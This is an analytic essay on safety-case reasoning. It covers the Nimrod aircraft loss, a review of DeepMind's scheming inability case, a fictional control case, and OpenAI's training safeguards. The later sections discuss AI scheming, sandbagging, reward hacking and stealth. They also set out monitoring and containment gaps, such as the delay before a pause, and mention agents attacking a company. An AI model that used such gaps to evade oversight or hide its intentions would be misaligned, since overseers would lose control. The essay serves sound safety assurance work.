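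An author can quickly check the split by trying to finish the sentence "This is a list of all the …" with one noun. If no noun fits, they can divide by component at this level and by phase at the next, so that the burner and the valve each have claims about start-up, normal running and shutdown.

Overlap between sub-claims is often harmless. If all the sub-claims are necessary, overlap only wastes some of the author's effort. Overlap matters when the author offers the sub-claims as separate reasons for believing the same thing. Suppose an ultrasonic survey found no cracks in a steel bridge, and an engineer also certified that it has none. Two independent checks would leave much less doubt than one, but if the engineer wrote the certificate from the survey without ever visiting the bridge, the certificate adds no evidence.

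The failed side-claim is that the sources are independent. A reviewer can test it by tracing each sub-claim back to the people, instruments and data behind it and checking whether any appear more than once. If any do, the author can merge the two claims or send the engineer to the bridge with a different instrument.

An author can also present alternatives as if all of them were needed, or present claims that are all needed as if they were alternatives. Two boxes below a parent claim look the same in either case. For example, a ship has two pumps to remove water from its hull, and its designers expect a small leak to let in at most 100 tonnes an hour. Either pump is enough if each can move 120 tonnes an hour, but the ship needs both if each can move only 60. An author who treats the smaller pumps as alternatives will conclude that the ship can cope with one pump out of action, when it would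 slowly fill with water.

The opposite mistake is less dangerous but can be expensive, because the owner may keep a ship in port to repair a pump it could have sailed without. A reviewer can find either mistake by deleting one sub-claim and checking whether the parent claim still follows. The author should write "both" or "either" in the rule and give the pump capacities that justify the choice. If either pump is enough, the author also needs a claim that one event, such as a power cut, will not stop both.

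### Claims and evidence that add nothing

In circular reasoning, an author uses the parent claim as its own support. For example, an author might claim that a pressure vessel is safe to operate because it meets its safety criteria, while a footnote defines those criteria as whatever safe operation requires. The step passes the entailment check because every claim implies itself. It fails on the side-claim that someone could establish the sub-claim without first establishing the parent. Greenwell and colleagues include both versions of this fault, repeating the claim as a premise and defining a key term so that the claim is trivially true.

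A reviewer can ask what measurement would support the sub-claim. If the only answer is "anything that shows the vessel is safe", the split has not advanced the argument. A better set of sub-claims would state the wall thickness, the highest working pressure and the pressure at which the relief valve opens. The author would then need a side-claim that a vessel with these properties is safe to operate, but engineers can investigate that.

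A term that changes meaning between levels, called "equivocation" in the taxonomy, is harder to notice because the words match. Suppose the parent claim is that no gas reaches a furnace after an operator presses the stop button. The sub-claims are that no gas can flow when the valve is closed and that pressing the button always closes the valve. The evidence for the second is a log from the control computer, in which "closed" means only that the computer sent the command to close. If the valve jams open, the log would still list it as closed while gas flows to the furnace.

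People do not reliably spot such words. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers each found two instances of misleading language in the vertical separation case, with none in common. They agreed more on the whole-airspace study, where both of A's examples were among B's six. Even a careful reader may miss the word, so it is safer to replace it with its definition at every level and check that the step still follows. The furnace argument could then use "commanded to close" for the computer's log and include the missing sub-claim that a valve commanded to close does close.

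The last gap is evidence attached to a claim with no reason given for why it bears on the claim. This was the most common fault in the vertical separation case, accounting for 16 of the 29 faults. For instance, one claim was that there was sufficient direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of its four premises was about validity. The other three were that people had specified various aspects of the training. Those three support the claim only if a specified course is a valid one. Nobody would defend that side-claim once it was written down, because a course can be specified in great detail and still be bad.

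It helps to ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. The author can repair the step by stating what the evidence does establish, such as "the course covers these six procedures", and then arguing from there to validity. Results from crews who had taken the course would be better still. If the author cannot connect the evidence to the claim, the evidence should come out, because irrelevant material can distract readers from how weak the support is. Greenwell and colleagues also have a category for this, "diversionary arguments".

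### The Nimrod safety case

The RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

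The safety case was meant to identify the hazards that could destroy the aircraft, assess each one, and show how the aircraft's design or its crew kept the risk under control. Because the argument goes hazard by hazard, its conclusion follows only if every hazard on the list has been dealt with. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", many with only a vague recommendation for further work, and 30 per cent "unclassified", without a rating of the risk.

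Other accounts give nearly the same proportions. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* gives 40 per cent as open and "over 30%" as unclassified, and Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that 40 per cent of the risks were not closed off or properly mitigated. All three accounts derive from the same inquiry, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Adding the two percentages would count some hazards twice, including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air through the fuselage. The share of hazards with unfinished work was therefore at least 40 per cent but below 70.

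The duct ignited the fire that destroyed XV230. By then, the project team had gone through the outstanding risks and rated H73 "tolerable".

Some of what went wrong was faulty inference. The conclusion did not follow when so many hazards were still open, however good the work on the others was. People accepted it partly because they already believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. This made the argument circular in practice, since the people who wrote it had already reached the conclusion they were documenting. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to discourage people from starting with the assumption that a system is safe.

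The flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked. Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 they added an air-conditioning pack that used the duct's hot air, and in about 1989 they installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling. So the fleet had flown with all three for only about half of those 30 years.

The safety case also did not account for an interaction between a fuel tank valve and a duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority, fuel most likely overflowed through the valve during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and leaked through joints and seals into the bay that contained the duct. Both parts were working as designed, but their positions created the danger because the valve was just in front of the bay. Crews had already seen fuel leave through such a valve and re-enter the aircraft further back. Showing that the valve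 and the duct each worked correctly would therefore not have ruled out the fire.

Engineers call this a zonal hazard. In British guidance, the AAPWG, a working group on ageing military aircraft, recommends a systematic search for such hazards. It says the whole aircraft will probably need searching if it has been modified or has been in service for some time, both of which were true of the Nimrod.

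Other faults were in the evidence. The safety case contained several statements about the aircraft that were simply wrong:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
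| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

A decomposition rule would not have exposed these errors, because an engineer with a perfect list of sub-claims would still have had to look inside the bay or ask somebody who worked on the aircraft. The leak figure was the easiest to check. If it applied to the whole aircraft, one leak a fortnight would require about 26 million flying hours a year, or roughly 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously.

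The statement about the insulation was false for the aircraft as it stood, but may have been closer to the truth for the aircraft as designed. To that extent, the authors also made an error of inference, because they used a claim about the design to support a claim about old aircraft in service. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases often ignored the effects of age, and he lists this among their common shortcomings.

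The executive summary mostly blames management. BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified, and gave the impression at the handover meetings that the work was finished. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave adds in *XV230 Chapter 13*, which covers cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, that managers did not monitor the trend in fuel leaks.

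A written rule probably would not have saved the aircraft. It could not have helped people who did not open the reports, and the project team could still have closed H73 by calling it tolerable. But a sentence on the first page such as "the aircraft is acceptably safe only if every hazard in the log is closed", with the number of hazards still open beside it, would have made the state of the work much harder to conceal. It would also have given QinetiQ's representative an obvious question to ask at the handover.

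The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires staff to mark a hazard as closed when it is no longer relevant, rather than delete it, which makes it possible to count the closed hazards. The log should also be the main source of the arguments in the safety case. A reviewer using such a log should read the reason for closing each serious hazard, not just count the closed ones.

### Signs and repairs

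The table lists the ten gaps, each with a sign a reviewer can look for and the usual repair. One faulty step may have several of these gaps.

| Gap | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sub-claim | The parent could be false while every sub-claim is true | Write the rule and derive the whole list again |
| Identified hazards treated as all hazards | "Identified" or "known" is in the sub-claims but not in the parent | Describe the search and what it rejected, or restrict the parent |
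| Sub-claims narrower than the parent | A system, condition or date limits a sub-claim but not the parent | Extend the evidence, argue that it carries over, or restrict the parent |
| Parts safe alone, harmful together | No claim is about a boundary or connection | Add claims about the interactions |
| Two dimensions mixed | No single noun completes "a list of all the …" | Use one dimension at each level |
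| Overlapping sub-claims counted separately | Two claims depend on the same data, instrument or person | Merge them, or obtain independent evidence |
| Alternatives confused with joint requirements | Deleting a sub-claim does not have the effect the author expects | Write "both" or "either" in the rule and justify it |
| Sub-claim restates the parent | Nobody can name a measurement that would support it | Replace it with claims that somebody can test |
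| Term changes meaning | The step fails when definitions replace the word | Use two terms and add a claim that connects them |
| Evidence with no stated bearing | The evidence would look the same if the claim were false | State what the evidence establishes and argue from there, or remove it |

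## A published AI safety case examined step by step

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that even if the model had such objectives, it would lack the abilities it needed to cause severe harm. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

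An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, followed in April 2026. The six reviewers, who included Robin Bloomfield, used Assurance 2.0 and each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. Some had never worked on a safety case. Two reviewers checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team also modelled the system, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

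The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms are harsher than a research paper would normally face.

### The logic of the argument

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is about a "model X" in a "deployment Y". It is that this model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its objectives differed from the intended ones. Two premises support the claim:

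1. To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge and to seek more. With H for "the model can cause severe harm", T for stealth and A for awareness, the argument has this form:

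H → (T and A)

not T, or not A

Therefore, not H

To see that the argument is valid, suppose that the model can cause severe harm. The first premise then implies that it has both abilities, but the second implies that it lacks at least one. This is a contradiction, so it follows from the premises that the model cannot cause severe harm.

The same reasoning would prove that a visitor with only one key cannot get into a safe with two locks. The logic is valid, but the premise that getting in requires both keys is false if the safe has a hole in the back. DeepMind's first premise likewise covers every route to severe harm in the deployment, including routes nobody has thought of, and it is false if any route does not require both abilities. The second premise is about one model, so tests can provide evidence for it, and it is true if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities.

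The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise. The reviewers list 20 defeaters, of which eleven concern the first premise or its support, eight concern the second, and one concerns the top claim. DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20.

DeepMind supports the stealth half of the first premise by comparing AI models with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. The reviewers say this comparison depends on three assumptions: that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will oversee AI models at least as closely as employees, and that models resemble people in the relevant ways. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only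 a short paragraph of reasoning.

For the half about situational awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus and two sources. The reviewers point out that one of the sources also describes failures that can happen without it, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

### What the reviewers found missing

The top claim in the diagram is broader than its support. DeepMind's text repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm through scheming in an internal deployment, but the claim has no such limit. The claim's wording, "could not", is also stronger than the abstract's "almost certainly incapable". Finally, the claim uses the placeholders "Model X" and "deployment Y", while the evidence comes from particular models.

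Several terms have no precise definition. DeepMind has elsewhere defined severe harm as harm serious enough to significantly affect humanity, and left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

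An argument that looks valid can fail if its terms are vague. The first premise refers to "basic" situational awareness and the second to "sufficient" awareness. Suppose a model could cause severe harm with awareness at level 3 on some scale, and the tests rule out only level 5. Both premises might be true if each referred to a different level, but the conclusion would not follow.

The term "the model" has a similar problem. Employees would use the language model with tools, stored memory and monitoring software. The reviewers described such a system as having eleven components, including the people who assign and review its work, and found that DeepMind's evaluations tested only one, the language model. The first premise has to hold for the whole system, because the other components may supply some of the ability the language model lacks.

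The reviewers also report that the argument has no side-warrants, their term for side-claims. Completeness here would mean that every route to severe harm requires both abilities. That is almost the same as the first premise, so a separate side-claim would add little. The more serious omission is a systematic analysis of the routes.

Finally, DeepMind attached evidence to claims without an argument to connect them. For example, the evaluation materials sit directly below the claim that the test tasks reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming. To judge such links, the reviewers asked whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The table lists their ratings of how strongly the results confirm each claim.

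| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The ratings fall because a poor result has other explanations. A model might fail an awareness test because it is bad at using tools or because it is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). DeepMind ran eleven evaluations of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted them as only about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth evaluations meaningfully supported the claim.

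The broad top claim and the unsupported first premise are more serious than the other findings because they would be faults in any notation. Departing from the conventions of CAE does not necessarily make an argument wrong, and DeepMind's readers could probably work out most of the missing explanations.

The reviewers also praised the safety case for its clear structure and thoughtful evaluations, and commended DeepMind for releasing the evaluations openly. They found the case more explicit about its possible defeaters than most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

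### How far the counter-examples reach

The reviewers challenged the first premise by looking for severe harm that had happened without exceptional concealment. They found two cases in which an ordinary change got past ordinary controls. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

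One of DeepMind's supporting claims is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage refutes this claim as worded, because its losses exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Knight Capital's trading loss is not a counterexample, because it was less than half that amount and nobody died.

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were accidents, not scheming. The engineers had no harmful intent to conceal, so the failures don't prove that sabotage would need no stealth. They do bear on scheming indirectly. DeepMind inferred that a model would need top human-level stealth because ordinary oversight supposedly stops everyone else. If ordinary oversight sometimes lets through a change with enormous consequences, a model may need less stealth than that. But nobody chose which errors would get through, so these cases are a poor guide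 to what a deliberate saboteur could achieve.

The reviewers briefly mention a closer example, the French bank Société Générale, which announced in 2008 that one of its traders had concealed huge unauthorised positions that cost it €4.9 billion. The trader acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was well above the threshold. DeepMind could reply that the trader must have had top human-level stealth, but if escaping oversight is enough to qualify, the first premise is true by definition and no evaluation could measure the ability in advance. The dispute cannot be settled until DeepMind defines the term.

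The counter-examples therefore refute a general claim about oversight and weaken the support for the stealth threshold. They do not settle whether severe harm through scheming requires considerable stealth.

### Whether "and" would repair the step

The second premise is a disjunctive claim that the model lacks one ability or the other. The reviewers recommend a conjunctive argument, in which DeepMind would have to establish that the model lacks both. They argue that a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm.

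That is an objection to the first premise, and the form was already valid. If DeepMind changed only the second premise, the first would be just as doubtful as before. The repair works if DeepMind also weakens the first premise to "severe harm requires at least one of the two abilities". The argument then becomes:

H → (T or A)

not T, and not A

Therefore, not H

This argument is also valid. The new first premise is easier to support because only a route that requires neither ability would refute it. The table compares what the two versions of the second premise would rule out.

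| What a route to severe harm requires | If the model lacks at least one ability | If the model lacks both |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | Blocked | Blocked |
| Only stealth | Possibly open | Blocked |
| Only situational awareness | Possibly open | Blocked |
| Neither | Possibly open | Possibly open |

This change makes the second premise harder to support. Suppose an assessor gives the model a 20 per cent chance of having each ability, and the two are independent. The chance that it has both, which would make the original premise false, is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The chance that it has at least one, which would make the conjunctive premise false, is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 per cent. DeepMind had already tested for both abilities, so it would not need a new kind of evidence, but the reviewers rated the existing evidence for each half of the conjunctive premise as weak.

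The bottom row of the table is the same in both versions. A conjunctive argument would still not cover an accident like CrowdStrike's. DeepMind would have to restrict the top claim to scheming or support further claims about other routes.

### Deriving the sub-claims from DeepMind's top claim

A reader given only the wording of the top claim could divide it by route to harm into at least five sub-claims. The reviewers discuss all five routes, though they did not derive them from the top claim alone.

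| Severe harm does not result from | How DeepMind deals with the route |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Argues that the model lacks a necessary ability |
| Misaligned behaviour that the model does not hide | Relies on oversight to stop it |
| Mistakes by the model or its users | Names this risk in other work |
| People who misuse the model | Assesses misuse separately in its safety framework |
| Several copies of the model acting together | Names risks from multiple agents in other work |

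Four of the five are outside the argument about scheming. DeepMind could reasonably cover them elsewhere, but then the top claim should be about scheming alone.

The result is different if the reader receives a narrower claim, that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming, along with DeepMind's apparent rule, which is to name the abilities that scheming requires and show that the model lacks one. Most readers would probably list stealth and situational awareness, and they might add long-term planning or technical skill. Those additions would not reveal a gap, because a model that needs four abilities and lacks one still cannot succeed. The list can therefore be incomplete without weakening the argument, but every ability the argument relies on must be necessary for every route to severe harm through scheming.

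The reader should therefore list routes and check what each one requires, as the reviewers did for several. In three of their scenarios, an employee makes an error such as giving the model too much access. The reviewers rated stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary in these scenarios, and considered all three moderately plausible without further defences.

DeepMind could rewrite the step with a generating rule:

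| Part of the step | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Parent claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the listed tools and permissions, cannot cause severe harm through scheming while employees of Google DeepMind use it |
| Rule | List every route from scheming to severe harm in this deployment, and write one claim that the model lacks an ability the route requires |
| Side-claims | The list of routes is complete, and nothing else in the system supplies the missing ability |

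This version does not assume that every route requires the same two abilities. One route might require stealth and another a technical skill that the model lacks. This version would take more work, and it would still be hard to support the claim that the list of routes is complete, but a reviewer could challenge that claim by naming a missing route.

The parent claim also needs to state the period it covers. DeepMind limited its conclusion to the models it tested and their immediate successors within four months. The reviewers note that developers work to improve some of the abilities the argument depends on, because situational awareness also makes a model more useful.

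### Contact with developers

DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review began. The reviewers understood from this that the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether the model was aligned or scheming. This is the closest thing to a reply in the published review. DeepMind also had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review records no comments.

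The clarification explains the wording but makes the argument harder to support. If the argument relies on oversight to prevent the harm, its conclusion depends on how well people and software supervise the model, and tests of the model's own abilities cannot establish that. This kind of argument is called a control argument.

The closest comparison the reviewers found was the work of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, one in October 2025 and another, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. The DeepMind reviewers say one difference is that they had limited contact with the developer. With closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early, because of problems they found in the first weeks, and asked the developer for the missing analysis of routes to harm. Instead, they spent much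 of their time producing a substitute for that analysis.

### The RobotCorp trial case

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Of the team, only Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield had worked on the DeepMind review. In the scenario, RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots.

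The team first considered reusing DeepMind's argument, but it assumed DeepMind's own oversight, which RobotCorp would not acquire with the model. Its $1 billion threshold for severe harm was also far too high for a robot maker. Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's supposed inability case was a control case.

RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team divides this claim by cause and gives each part an allowance:

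| Cause of harm | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Under the side-warrant for the split, every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so the allowances can be added, and a scenario with several causes belongs to the branch for its main cause. The team adds the defeater that nobody has yet tested this rule on scenarios with several causes.

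Because the rule is explicit, a reader can find a possible gap in it. The team defines scheming as intentional and covert, so an agent that openly pursued the wrong objective would not be scheming. It is unclear whether its behaviour would count as a mistake. The team could close the gap by defining "mistake" as any harm without malice or scheming, but the separate argument about mistakes would then have to cover open misalignment.

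A second problem shows up in the allowances. The team divides harm from scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's other systems, but has not yet set an allowance for either. The claim about the robots' software already permits a probability of up to 1 in 40,000, which is the whole allowance for scheming, so nothing is left for harm through the other systems.

Further down, the team claims that oversight will catch harmful code before it enters the product. The argument depends on four properties: the checks cover every change, they are independent of one another, they consider changes in combination, and the company responds when they find something. The side-warrant is that these four are together enough against an adversary of a stated skill, as long as no two can fail for the same reason. Below it are five claims, because independence is split into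 one claim about automated tools and another about human reviewers.

The RobotCorp team's most useful change was to withdraw a warrant from DeepMind's argument, which assumed that oversight works as well on AI models as on people. The team decided that this warrant was not helping the case because no measurement could support or refute it. They replaced it with a claim that the checks will detect a stated proportion of test changes written to resemble an attack. The team had recorded ten defeaters against the old oversight argument. The new claim made four of them irrelevant, because those four challenged the assumption that a human reviewer could outsmart the agent. Three others concerned timing and needed claims of their own. For example, the company may discover harmful code only after it has shipped.

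The case is far from finished. The team lists 18 defeaters and has not derived the target of 1 in 10,000 or gathered most of the evidence. The team also changed the decision that the case supports, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on controls. A fictional company loses nothing by admitting all this, so the trial is weak evidence that real developers would be as candid. The trial does show that a team of this size can write down the rule and the side-warrant for the main splits in a frontier AI safety case within 12 weeks.

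Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers would then have to rely on arguments about control or alignment, which usually have more parts and so need more side-claims.

### OpenAI's three safeguards

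OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

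According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes removing flawed tasks that reward a model for cheating. Containment means securing the isolated environments in which models run, and monitoring means detecting misaligned actions and alerting someone who can respond.

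In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the three as core parts of the technology stack. The decomposition rule "one claim for each part of the technology stack" would not produce these three, because a reader applying it would be more likely to list the training data, the model, the software that scores its answers, the computers and the network.

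OpenAI's earlier explanation suggests a better rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security limits what a model can reach, and monitoring detects concerning behaviour so that people can respond. The rule could be "Write one claim for each way a safeguard can reduce harm from a model's actions." Someone using this rule would probably arrive at prevention, limitation, and detection with a response. They might also add recovery, such as restoring damaged systems, which none of the three headings obviously covers.

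The rule also makes the scope clearer because it is about harm from the model's own actions, so it would not produce a claim about outsiders stealing the model. A safety case with these three branches should have a parent claim such as "this training run will not cause serious harm through the model's actions", rather than "this training run is safe".

The author must then state how the three claims combine. If the safeguards are backups for one another, harm happens only when all three fail. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single cause, such as stolen administrator credentials, disables both containment and monitoring, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred, and a cause common to all three could raise it to one in ten. The side-claim about shared causes therefore affects the result more than a modest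 improvement in any one safeguard would.

Monitoring may also depend on containment rather than back it up. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicated a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was false before they were expected to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for nearly an hour, and monitoring would prevent harm only if containment held for that long or the model could do little damage in the meantime. The September proposal adds an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, but the safety case would still need a claim about what can happen before the pause.

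The list of safeguards has already changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and organises its protections in four layers: sandboxing (running models in isolated environments), monitoring, alignment and system-level controls. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

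The change from three to four is reasonable, since the November post covers deployment as well as training. But a safety case divided by stage, and then by layer within each stage, would need a rule and a side-claim at both levels. The side-claim for the stages would have to cover the transitions between them, such as when a model that was safe without internet access begins to use tools at employees' desks. OpenAI requires a safety review before each transition, which could supply some of the evidence.

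Under the September proposal, Bu reports, a second team member would look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report, to which the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. The dissenter would be more likely to find missing sub-claims if they started with a reconstruction test.
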